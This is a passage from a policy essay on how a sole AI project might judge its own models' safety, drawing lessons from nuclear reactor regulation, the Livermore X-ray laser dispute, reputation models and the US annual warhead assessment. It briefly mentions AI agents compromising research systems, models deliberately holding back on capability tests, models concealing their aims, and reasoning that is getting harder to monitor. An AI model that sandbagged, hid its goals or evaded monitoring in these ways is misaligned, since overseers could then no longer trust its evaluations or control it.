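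But Weinberg also disagreed with the AEC about which reactor to build. He favoured a molten-salt design that competed with Shaw's breeder for money. *Milton Shaw Part I* (2008), a post on the pro-nuclear blog Nuclear Green, quotes an interview in which Weinberg said that Shaw was wholly intent on carrying out his orders to build the breeder. Weinberg thought the AEC had found his own views out of touch with the industry's direction. Nobody can say how much his safety warnings contributed to his removal, and his description of Shaw suggests that Shaw acted out of obedience as much as belief.

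The record clearly shows that the AEC concealed bad results and neglected research its advisers wanted, but not that the commissioners secretly thought reactors were unsafe. Seaborg seems to have been sincerely untroubled, which fits mission identity better than a cynical cover-up.

It is harder to settle whether that confidence was justified. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) pointed out that the AEC had relied on computer models and had never completed an experimental test of the emergency system. Walker notes that the open questions could eventually be resolved, and that the AEC could always have limited the plants' power. The regulators were also strict at times. They had refused General Electric's request to relax other safety features in return for better emergency cooling, and the interim standards forced two reactors in Florida to cut their peak operating temperatures by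 an estimated 7 or 8 per cent.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into one agency to develop energy technology and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to judge its safety. Critics had long complained that the AEC inspected itself, but Nixon supported a new agency partly because he wanted faster licensing. The NRC began work in January 1975.

Four years later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open and let the cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. Both the old agency and the new one had assumed that such an accident would most likely start with a large pipe breaking, and had paid much less attention to small failures. After the split, the regulators no longer had to promote nuclear power, but they still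 shared the industry's idea of how a reactor would fail.

### The belief that a careful group must build first

Leading AI companies have their own mission, based on the belief that people who take the dangers of AI seriously should build the most capable systems. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. OpenAI also argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society.

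Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 15 per cent chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 15 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 10 per cent. Joining is then worthwhile, unless the extra competition makes both developers hurry. If haste adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the average returns to 15 per cent, and joining has not reduced the risk.

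A sole project can't justify going ahead by pointing to a careless domestic rival, because nobody else in the country will take its place if it waits. If another year of work would cut its own risk from 5 to 3 per cent, approving the model now adds two percentage points of risk. The project also loses a way to check its belief that it is careful, because outsiders have no other domestic developer's tests to compare with its own.

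The part of the argument about foreign rivals still applies. If an adversary's AI would carry a 15 per cent risk of an accident, waiting the year is still safer unless the adversary has more than about a one in six chance of finishing first in that time. This counts only accidents, so someone who also feared what the adversary would do with a working system would accept less delay. The AI's potential benefits are also still a reason not to wait, since some people would die before it arrived.

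Some safety research also requires a capable model to study, whether or not the project has competitors. That is a good reason to build one and examine it under safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let it do the project's own research.

OpenAI's charter at least included a condition for giving up the race. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. People who hold the belief for its stated reasons should be able to name such a condition. A sole project's founders could write theirs down before they have a model to defend.

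### When a mission makes people stricter

A strong sense of mission can also lead people to refuse to declare a system safe. Many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees in Mills's report thought their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release, and some of them probably joined because they cared about safety. Weinberg, who had devoted his career to reactors, seems to have worried about accidents partly because he wanted nuclear power to last.

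The US Navy's reactor programme shows that an organisation with a strong mission can judge its own work strictly for decades. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it into the 1980s, the programme developed reactors, trained the officers who ran them and set its own safety standards. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. However, its officers had to live beside the reactors, while people who approve an AI model for use elsewhere are not as directly exposed to the risks.

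Shaw had worked under Rickover before he joined the AEC, and he brought demanding standards with him. He insisted on them even for the Idaho reactor that would test emergency cooling. The contractor objected that a reactor intended to suffer an accident didn't need to meet commercial standards, and that applying them would cause long delays. Shaw refused to relax them because he didn't want faulty parts to spoil the results. His insistence helped to delay the tests.

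## Leaders' reputations and public promises

A leader who has lost faith in a project may still keep it going because stopping would suggest that starting it was a mistake. Economists have modelled this motive without assuming that the leader is biased or confused about sunk costs. In their models, persisting with a failing project is sensible for the leader but harms the organisation.

### Why a leader might persist

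Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut proposed this explanation in 1989. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) extends it to leaders who can leave before the failure becomes known.

The model has able leaders, who usually choose the right project, and ordinary ones, who choose correctly only half the time. Nobody, including the leader, knows which kind a particular leader is. After choosing, the leader learns privately whether the project will fail and decides whether to stop it. Outsiders see only that decision, and the leader's pay depends on what they infer from it.

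In a hypothetical group of 100 directors, half are able. The able directors choose good projects 80 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent of the time, so 65 directors have good projects and 35 have bad ones. Only 10 of those 35 are able. In this example, 40 per cent of the directors with bad projects carry on anyway.

| What outsiders see | Able directors | Ordinary directors | Chance that the director is able |
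|---|---|---|---|
| The project continues | 44 | 35 | 56% |
| The project stops | 6 | 15 | 29% |

Outsiders initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a director is able. They lower that estimate to 29 per cent if the director stops the project and raise it to 56 per cent if the director continues. They can't tell a director who hides a failure from one whose project is sound, so hiding a failure makes a director look better than admitting it does.

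This advantage lasts only until the failure becomes public. A director who is still in the job drops to 29 per cent too, and may face a penalty for the wasted money. One who has already left escapes the penalty, and outsiders can't be sure why they went.

In an AI project, the private news would be a bad test result, and stopping would mean withholding approval from a model that the director had said would be safe. The damage to the director's reputation depends on how common such failures are. If able directors' models failed their first tests 60 per cent of the time and ordinary directors' models 70 per cent, admitting a failure would lower the perceived chance that a director is able only from 50 to 46 per cent.

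Whether a leader escalates, or commits further to a failing course, also depends on who else sees the results. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) found in experiments that a gap in information plays a key role in whether people escalate, and noted that organisations can change that gap. An AI project could, for instance, send test results to an outside assessor at the same time as it sends them to the director.

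A leader may also want to look like a fast learner. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) shows that such a manager exaggerates what they know at first, but eventually becomes unwilling to change investments in response to new information. A new director might therefore redirect an AI project too boldly, and a few years later dismiss a test result that contradicts the plan.

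### What happens when the leader changes

If leaders keep failing projects alive to protect their reputations, organisations should stop more of those projects after the leader leaves. Consistent with this, the Californian banks in *Escalation at the credit window* wrote off more bad loans after senior executives left. Chulkov and Barron looked for a similar pattern in 3,061 American companies between 1993 and 2017. When a chief executive left unexpectedly, the accounts published just afterwards were more likely to report newly discontinued operations. Return on assets was also about 4 percentage points lower, relative to the industry, than otherwise expected.

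Planned successions had no significant effect of this kind. Poor published results did not predict unexpected departures, so the companies were probably not just reacting to bad figures. But their boards may have known the bad news privately, and 198 of the 1,454 unexpected departures were firings. Departures through illness or death would be the best test, because the company's performance is unlikely to cause them. They had no significant effect, but there were only 127 of them, too few to rule out an effect.

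Leaving early may also protect a reputation. In the same data, 13.2 per cent of chief executives who resigned went on to become top executives at another company in the sample, compared with 3.8 per cent of those who were fired. Good executives also get more offers, which could explain some of that difference.

State-owned banks in India offer a cleaner comparison, because their chiefs leave at a retirement age fixed by the government, however well the bank is doing. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 such changes. New chiefs raised provisions for bad loans relative to income by 8.5 per cent in their first quarter. Lending fell by 7 per cent in the year of the change.

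Sarkar and colleagues doubt that the new chiefs were exposing their predecessors' mistakes. The fall in lending did not come from ending loans that their predecessors had kept renewing to hide defaults, and share prices dropped by 1.7 per cent around the new chiefs' first results. They argue that the new chiefs didn't yet know what they had inherited and were protecting themselves. They found no similar changes in state-owned companies outside banking.

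A new director of an AI project might also hesitate to approve a predecessor's model, because they would have to answer for any disaster. This caution would prevent some premature declarations of safety but also delay good models, and it would probably fade once the director had a model of their own to defend.

### The X-ray laser at Livermore

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was developing an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion in space, to destroy Soviet missiles as part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars". Edward Teller, who in 1942 had raised the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, helped found the laboratory and championed the laser. He and Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons work that included it, disagreed about its performance. Nobody was declaring it safe, so the dispute bears only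 indirectly on premature declarations of safety.

*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reconstructs the correspondence. In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that test measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter calling the agreement only "qualitative" and warning that many physics questions remained open. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist himself and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

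A year later Teller told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that one laser module "the size of an executive desk" might shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. This design, Super-Excalibur, was mostly theoretical and had never been tried in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a correction calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it, this time because it asked Nitze for specific funding. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He never corrected a related letter to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser.

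Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. He later complained that staying would have lent his technical credibility to the claims and that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). The newspaper also reported that promising reports about the laser had helped the laboratory win more federal money.

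### What GAO and its critics disagreed about

GAO found that the laboratory's official statements, including Woodruff's own, resembled most of the statements he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff had told Keyworth and other officials that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. The Energy Department had earlier asked two physicists to investigate. One of them, John Foster, reported that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled, but he was a former director of Livermore.

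Critics rejected GAO's findings. Plotkin (1988), who co-chaired a scientists' group whose members largely opposed Star Wars, wrote that Livermore's own scientists had substantiated Woodruff's allegations. In 1989 Representative Pete Stark asked GAO to retract the report, which he called "inaccurate, misleading, and biased." GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. It said it had accurately reported what the scientists told it at the time, though some might have changed their minds since.

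GAO compared Teller's claims with the laboratory's official ones without judging whether either was correct. The similarity between them is weak evidence that Teller was right, because the whole programme depended on the same funding. The record supports Woodruff on the most ambitious claim. GAO found no official estimate of when Super-Excalibur might reach its goal, Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the desk-sized weapon, and the United States never built the laser.

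The case fits the reputation model only partly. Nothing in GAO's review shows that Teller privately expected the laser to fail, and he may simply have been an optimist. Livermore also competed with Los Alamos for weapons work, so this was not a case of a sole project.

Teller's claims went in writing to Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane. Woodruff drafted corrections but did not send them because the director objected. He put his views to Keyworth and Nitze in person but had no chance to do so with McFarlane. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports that when the dispute became public, the energy secretary, John Herrington, warned weapons scientists against airing such disagreements and said, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." The director of a sole AI project could likewise discourage written warnings without lying, and some of the officials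 who relied on the project might then hear only the optimistic account.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

A leader who publicly commits to a target date risks their reputation if the project misses it, even if there is no rival. Outsiders might never notice a change to a private plan, but they will notice a missed public date. The leader chose the date and can move it, unlike the date of an election or a summit, but moving it suggests that the original judgement was poor. A secret project can't make public promises, but its director can make the same promise to a president or to the legislators who control its budget.

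In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company had met the first target and was making strong progress towards the second, due in March 2028. The automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

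OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met the target for the intern. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for that, but a stricter judge might have concluded that OpenAI missed the target. Such loose wording may relieve some of the pressure on safety, because a leader can keep the promise by measuring generously instead of approving a risky model.

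OpenAI also slowed down as the first date approached. In July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research systems, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, but in the workloads it analysed, other models used about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. A sole project whose promise depended on a single model would find it harder to keep that promise under such restrictions. OpenAI has commercial rivals, so its behaviour can't show how a public target would affect a project without them.

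### A leader with no rivals for comparison

The director of a sole project cannot be embarrassed by a rival's success, but cannot point to a rival's failure as an excuse either. Suppose that half of all directors are able and that a target is equally likely to be easy or hard to meet. Suppose also that able directors miss easy targets 10 per cent of the time and hard ones 70 per cent of the time, while ordinary directors miss them 50 and 90 per cent of the time.

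When a project has no rivals, outsiders can't tell whether its task was easy. If it misses a target, they put the chance that its director is capable at 36 per cent. They put that chance at 17 per cent if several rivals have met similar targets, because they can then conclude that the task was easy, and at 44 per cent if the rivals are late too.

The average across all directors who miss their targets is 36 per cent, with or without rivals. But the director of a sole project has more to lose when the task is hard, which is when a delay is most likely to be justified. If making a model safe turned out to be much harder than expected, that director might seem incompetent, because there would be no rivals' delays to point to, as there could be among competing companies.

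These figures measure only what outsiders infer about a leader's ability. The failure of a country's only project would also be a national failure, which could make it more humiliating. The director of a state project, however, might share the blame with the ministers who approved it. A government could also compare its project with a foreign adversary's, but it may know too little about the adversary's progress to judge its own director fairly.

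### When fear of a disaster restrains a leader

Fear of blame for a disaster can also make a leader cautious, but mainly if the harm would appear soon and people could trace it to the leader's decision. The reputation model shows how much both conditions matter.

In the table above, a director who hides a failure has a reputation 27 points higher than one who admits it. Suppose that each year of this advantage is worth 27 units to the director, and that discovery brings a penalty of 81. The director then gains from hiding the failure if discovery takes more than three years. If there is a one in three chance that anyone will trace the failure to the director, the director can expect to gain if discovery takes more than one year. Frequent changes of leader strengthen the incentive to hide failures, because a director may have left before the harm appears and a successor may get the blame.

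Approving an unsafe model is even harder to deter than making a failed investment, because the model may never do any harm. If approval carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, an 81-unit penalty amounts to an expected loss of only about 1.6 units, even if everyone would know whom to blame. The director gains more than that from one month of the better reputation. The penalty would have to be 1,350 units to outweigh a full year of it. But the director has only one career to lose, so the penalty for a disaster that kills a thousand people can't be a thousand times the penalty for one that kills a single person.

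Leaders may go ahead even when harm is likely and would be quick to appear and easy to trace. Any fault in HealthCare.gov would show soon after the launch, but officials still opened the site on time, perhaps because a delay was certain to embarrass them and launching on time might not.

A leader can also stake their reputation on caution, as the vaccine companies did in 2020 when they pledged to wait for the results of large trials. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its work if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. But outsiders can roughly check whether OpenAI has an automated researcher by March 2028, while they would struggle to establish that it had accepted an unacceptable risk. So its leaders would probably damage their reputations more by missing the date than by breaking their safety promise.

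## Annual assessment of nuclear weapons without explosive tests

A promise to avoid unacceptable risk is easier to enforce if officials must assess the risk in writing by a fixed date. American nuclear weapons officials have done this every year since 1996. Contractors run the laboratories that design the warheads, but the government is their only customer. The director who judges a warhead usually leads the laboratory that designed it. The annual assessment is probably the most complete working example of a state judging its own dangerous technology when it has no commercial rivals.

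Officials judge whether each warhead is safe to keep and whether it would explode as designed, though public documents cover the second question much more. A dud would weaken the country's deterrent, which is a different kind of harm from an AI system escaping control. But like someone assessing an AI system, a director has to state their confidence in something nobody can fully test, while superiors may hope for a particular answer.

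### From explosive tests to a yearly letter

The United States held its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Until then, such tests had been critical to evaluating and certifying warheads, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), which describes the assessment in detail. In 1995 President Clinton backed a treaty to ban them and ordered yearly reports on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable. As a condition of his support, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of energy and defence reported that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. Without that condition, an official who doubted a warhead might have seen little point in saying so.

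The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, but the United States kept its moratorium on testing. Congress then made the annual assessment a legal requirement in the defence act for fiscal year 2003, so a president can no longer end it alone.

Clinton's order used the word "certification", but officials now reserve it for a laboratory director's one-time finding that a warhead meets its military requirements, can withstand the conditions between storage and target, and fits its missile or aircraft. The warhead then stays certified until someone decertifies or retires it. The yearly assessment determines whether each type still meets the standards of its original certification.

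The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who thinks a warhead has become unfit. This default makes sense for an object that changes slowly and has already passed explosive tests, but it would be a poor one for a new AI model, which has no earlier certification to rely on.

### Who reports, and what each rule guards against

Section 6117 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, now requires four officials to report by 1 December each year on the weapons for which they are responsible. Three of the officials head national laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. The fourth official heads Strategic Command, the military command that would use the weapons.

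The secretaries of defence and energy must pass these reports to the president "without change" by 1 February, though they can add comments. The president must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If the president doesn't, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 30 March, so withholding a report would keep its findings from the committees for about two weeks.

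Roy Woodruff's director at Livermore twice preferred that he not send a written correction. These rules would have helped someone in Woodruff's position only if the director had agreed with him, because they protect the report after it leaves the laboratory, and the director still decides what goes into it. Terry Wallace, then the director of Los Alamos, wrote in *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018) that nobody can change the specifics of the letter once the laboratory has issued it.

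The law also specifies questions that the officials must answer, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject. Each report must state whether an explosive test is necessary and, if so, which test and why no alternative would work. It must also list tests that might be valuable but aren't necessary, so a director with moderate doubts can record those doubts without calling for an end to the moratorium. Each official must disclose anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately, so an assessor who had skipped some tests for lack of time or money would have to say so.

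Strategic Command has a different interest from the laboratories, because its commander did not design the warheads but would have to rely on them, including any that were faulty. A group of experts, many of them retired from the laboratories or the armed services, advises the commander and points out where it disagrees with the laboratories.

Some of these disagreements have reached the president and Congress. According to GAO, the summary sent to them in March 2006 highlighted that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed over whether their scientific tools were adequate. It also recorded that the directors and the commander disagreed over the long-term need for nuclear testing. The yearly conclusion that no test is needed is therefore more than a formality, though officials have never said that a test was needed.

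More than 1,000 people contribute to the assessment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the cycle takes about 14 months. Work on this scale can also leave nobody feeling responsible for the whole, as happened with the security approval for HealthCare.gov. But each laboratory director signs a separate letter about a few named weapons, which makes it easier to see who vouched for each one.

A 14-month cycle is too slow for emergencies. Officials told GAO that if an urgent problem required a test, they would notify the president and Congress immediately. They would first consider replacing parts, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some of the warheads or approving exceptions to the military requirements. An exception may be harmless if the requirement was stricter than necessary, but it also allows officials to pass a weapon by lowering the standard.

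### Margins and uncertainties

Each year the laboratories take weapons at random from the stockpile, dismantle them and test the parts. They also flight-test some of the weapons without a nuclear explosive. If they find a fault that might matter, they investigate its cause and extent. Los Alamos and Livermore use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to judge whether the warhead would still explode as designed.

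The analysts list the factors most critical to the explosion. For each one, they estimate the margin, which is the distance between the factor's expected value and the point where the weapon would fail to work as designed. They also estimate how far off that margin could be. Confidence depends on the ratio of the margin to this uncertainty, so a small margin known precisely may justify more confidence than a large margin with an equally large uncertainty.

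A modern warhead has two stages, and the first has to release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that the second stage needs at least 100 units of energy and the first is expected to supply 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. Fifteen years later, ageing has cut the expected output to 120, and the uncertainty has grown to 14 because no test ever included parts that old. The margin is then 20 and the ratio about 1.4.

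| Condition of the warhead | Expected output | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 130 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| After 15 years | 120 | 20 | 14 | 1.4 |
| After 15 years, with worn parts replaced | 130 | 30 | 14 | 2.1 |
| After 15 years, with more experiments | 120 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| After 15 years, with the uncertainty understated | 120 | 20 | 9 | 2.2 |

Replacing parts restores the margin, and experiments reduce the uncertainty. The last row shows how pressure could affect the assessment without anyone falsifying a measurement. If analysts persuaded themselves that the uncertainty was 9 instead of 14, the weapon would appear to be in better condition than one with new parts, although nothing about it had improved. If the uncertainty is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the true chance that the first stage falls short is about 8 per cent, but the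 report would imply about 1 per cent.

A reviewer would therefore naturally start with the uncertainty figure. The laboratories check their computer simulations against records of past explosions, which limits how optimistic an analyst's estimates can be. But the ratios cover only the listed factors, so a weapon with excellent figures for every one of them could still fail because of a factor nobody listed.

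### Rival laboratories as reviewers

The law requires each laboratory head to set up a red team, a group of experts who challenge the laboratory's findings, with members from both of the other laboratories. Someone who has spent a career at Livermore is less likely to identify with a Los Alamos warhead, and has no reputation to lose if it proves faulty. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore were also competing to design a replacement warhead, so the state had kept a form of rivalry between them without a market.

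In 2007, red team members could interview staff without telling managers in advance. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own, couldn't run experiments or collect data, and depended on figures from the people they were reviewing. Each team reported to the director of the laboratory under review, and at Los Alamos its findings went only to the director and senior weapons managers.

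The director's letter must include a concise summary of the red team's findings. The law doesn't require the director to send the full findings to the president or Congress, so the person the red team criticises decides how to condense its findings.

The U.S. Code allows, but does not require, a stronger review. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, can set up "dual validation teams" of experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. These teams must have access to all the data from inspections and past explosions, make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. Wallace reports hearing from independent assessment teams at Livermore as well as from the red team before signing the letter in 2018.

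Rival laboratories can still go easy on each other, because Livermore's experts know that Los Alamos will review Livermore's warheads in turn, and both laboratories would suffer if Congress lost faith in the programme. They may also miss the same faults. If each laboratory missed 20 of every 100 faults, and their oversights were independent, about 4 would escape both. But if 10 of the 100 were undetectable by the methods the laboratories share, and each laboratory missed another 10 at random, about 11 would escape both. A reviewer with different methods might help more than another reviewer with the same training.

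### Budgets, secrecy and a disputed warhead

The programme of inspection, simulation and experiment that makes explosive testing unnecessary also pays a large part of the laboratories' costs. A director who reported that the programme had failed would call that funding into question. Reporting that every warhead was sound and needed no further work would not help the budget either. The most convenient finding for the laboratories is that the weapons are sound for now but will need further investment. That may also be true, since the weapons are ageing, so outsiders can't tell from the finding alone whether it is biased. NNSA has recognised the problem and instructs laboratory staff not to use their technical reports to advocate particular upgrades or facilities.

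A current dispute concerns a possible bias towards alarm. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to speed up production of warhead cores. They argue that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, doesn't think the plutonium's ageing justifies the rush. NNSA at first withheld even the unclassified summary of JASON's study, then released it in the summer of 2026.

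Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge such disputes. Thom Mason, who succeeded Wallace at Los Alamos, recalls in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (2021) that several of the early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long. The law now requires the whole submission to Congress to be classified. Some details would help an enemy, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing a director's letter with the evidence for it, or finding out whether a warning weakened from one year to the next.

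Even official overseers can lack access to information. In the summer of 2026, the chair of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of work at the weapons sites, complained to Congress about the site in Nevada. The chair wrote that the board had been denied operational databases, schedules of highly hazardous activities and unredacted reports from senior officials, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). The board has no role in the annual assessment.

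The best-known public dispute about reliability concerned the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In 2005 the New York Times reported that some weapons scientists believed it had a design flaw that could make it explode with far less force than intended. They mainly doubted that its thin metal case would hold together long enough for the first stage to set off the second. The government denied there was a flaw, and later extended the warhead's life without an explosive test.

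Outsiders could not tell who was right because the relevant data are secret. The case also shows that a yearly assessment that looks for changes since certification is better at finding damage from age than at finding a mistake in the original design.

Congress has tried to protect the people who sign the assessments. Under *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, a section of the U.S. Code that dates from 1997, no one may act against or otherwise constrain a laboratory director for giving the president or Congress a professional view of the weapons' safety or reliability. An earlier version applied only to the president's representatives.

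The same protection covers the heads of the production plants and members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body that coordinates the two departments. The section doesn't mention ordinary staff or red team members. In 2014 Los Alamos laid off a policy specialist after he published an article calling for the abolition of nuclear arms, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014). The laboratory attributed the layoff to a lack of funds.

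### President Trump's call for new tests

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The latest annual assessment had been complete since 22 September, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz pointed out in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz* that the directors, the commander and both secretaries had found no scientific, technical or military need for explosive tests in any year since 1996.

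Trump's officials did not change that answer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the day after the announcement, Richard Correll, the president's nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal's reliability. He added that the order did not necessarily mean detonating a weapon. In March 2026 he again supported the finding that existing work was sufficient, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026).

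The laboratories seem to have objected in private. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) reported that laboratory officials would join the energy secretary, Chris Wright, and the head of NNSA, Brandon Williams, in trying to dissuade the White House from explosive tests. An Energy Department spokesperson disputed this and said the administration was exploring all options. One of CNN's sources thought that getting scientifically useful data would take at least 36 months, and that a test that just made the ground shake could happen sooner but would only be a political signal.

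Former directors could speak more freely. Siegfried Hecker, who once led Los Alamos, told the New York Times that the country had "much more to lose" than to gain from testing.

By May 2026 Wright was saying publicly that explosive tests were unnecessary, but he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still choose them for other reasons (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada helped introduce a bill to stop a president from deciding alone to resume tests (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed*, 2026). An underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) said it was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

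The episode is moderately good evidence that the assessment can withstand a president's wishes. The officials had recorded their answer before Trump's announcement, so they would have looked suspicious if they had suddenly found that the weapons needed testing. But Trump never claimed that the warheads were unreliable, so he was not asking anyone to reverse a technical judgement. The assessment also gives the officials no veto. An AI assessor with the same powers could make sure that a president knew a model was unsafe, but the president could still order the project to use it.

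### What an AI project could copy

The reporting rules would be fairly easy to copy. The laboratory directors in a sole AI project could write separate letters about each model and send them unchanged to the head of government by a fixed date. The legislature, or one of the safety boards proposed for AI, could receive copies. A candour law should cover testers as well as directors, because the testers would see a bad result first.

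Copying the rival laboratories would be harder. A government that merged several companies might want to put everyone in one team to save money. Two teams with separate leaders would cost more and might compete for approval, but each would have the skill to examine the other's models. Their reviewers would need their own computing power, since a red team that can't run experiments has to trust the developers' tests.

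The technical basis of the assessment carries over to AI much less well. Los Alamos counts 1,054 American nuclear tests, and its archive holds tens of millions of records on weapons research. The physics is largely settled, and the same warhead types have been in service for decades. An AI developer can run far more tests than a bomb designer could, but most of those tests are on models it will soon replace. If a project produced a new model every six months, a 14-month assessment of one model would end after the project had produced two newer ones.

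Margins could still be useful for abilities that a project can measure. Suppose assessors decide that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete half of a set of cyberattack tasks. A model that completes 20 per cent, with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, has a margin of 30 points and a ratio of margin to uncertainty of 3. If its successor completes 45 per cent with the same uncertainty, the ratio drops to 0.5. Warheads seldom change that quickly. The measurement could also be too low if the testers used poor methods or if the model, unlike a warhead, deliberately held back.

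It is even harder to calculate a margin for the danger that a model is concealing its aims, because nobody knows which internal factors belong on the list or at what value they become dangerous. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, might eventually supply such a list. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted away from fully explaining how models work, which has proven difficult, and towards safety research that could help within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress, and Anthropic uses them in monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

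Smith (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The prospects for interpretability may be better than these decisions suggest. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one of its tests, removing the weakest 92 per cent of certain neuron activations worsened the model's predictions by only 2.9 per cent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but notes that outsiders can't know whether it applies to leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

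Assessors can check a model partly by reading its written reasoning, but this method may be getting less reliable. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Under a rule like the nuclear law's, a director would have to disclose that this makes the model harder to judge. The law does not specify what should happen next. An old warhead stays in service when its assessor is unsure, but an AI project would need a rule to hold back a new model when its assessors report that they can't tell whether it is safe.

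## Dissent when there is nowhere else to work

An assessor may report that nobody can tell whether a model is safe, and the project may use it anyway. The assessor can then resign or keep objecting from inside. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting to its faults "voice", and applied the same terms to customers who switch suppliers or complain.

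Exit conveys less information than voice. A manager who loses ten engineers learns that something is wrong but not what it is. But voice takes effort from the objector and can expose them to reprisals, while everyone shares the benefit.

Hirschman argued that exit, or leaving, can strengthen or weaken voice, or complaining from within. Managers listen harder to people they are afraid of losing. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and those who remain complain less. He got the idea from Nigeria's state railway, which performed badly even though it had to compete with lorries. Its most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for better service, and the railway could do without their money because the state covered its losses.

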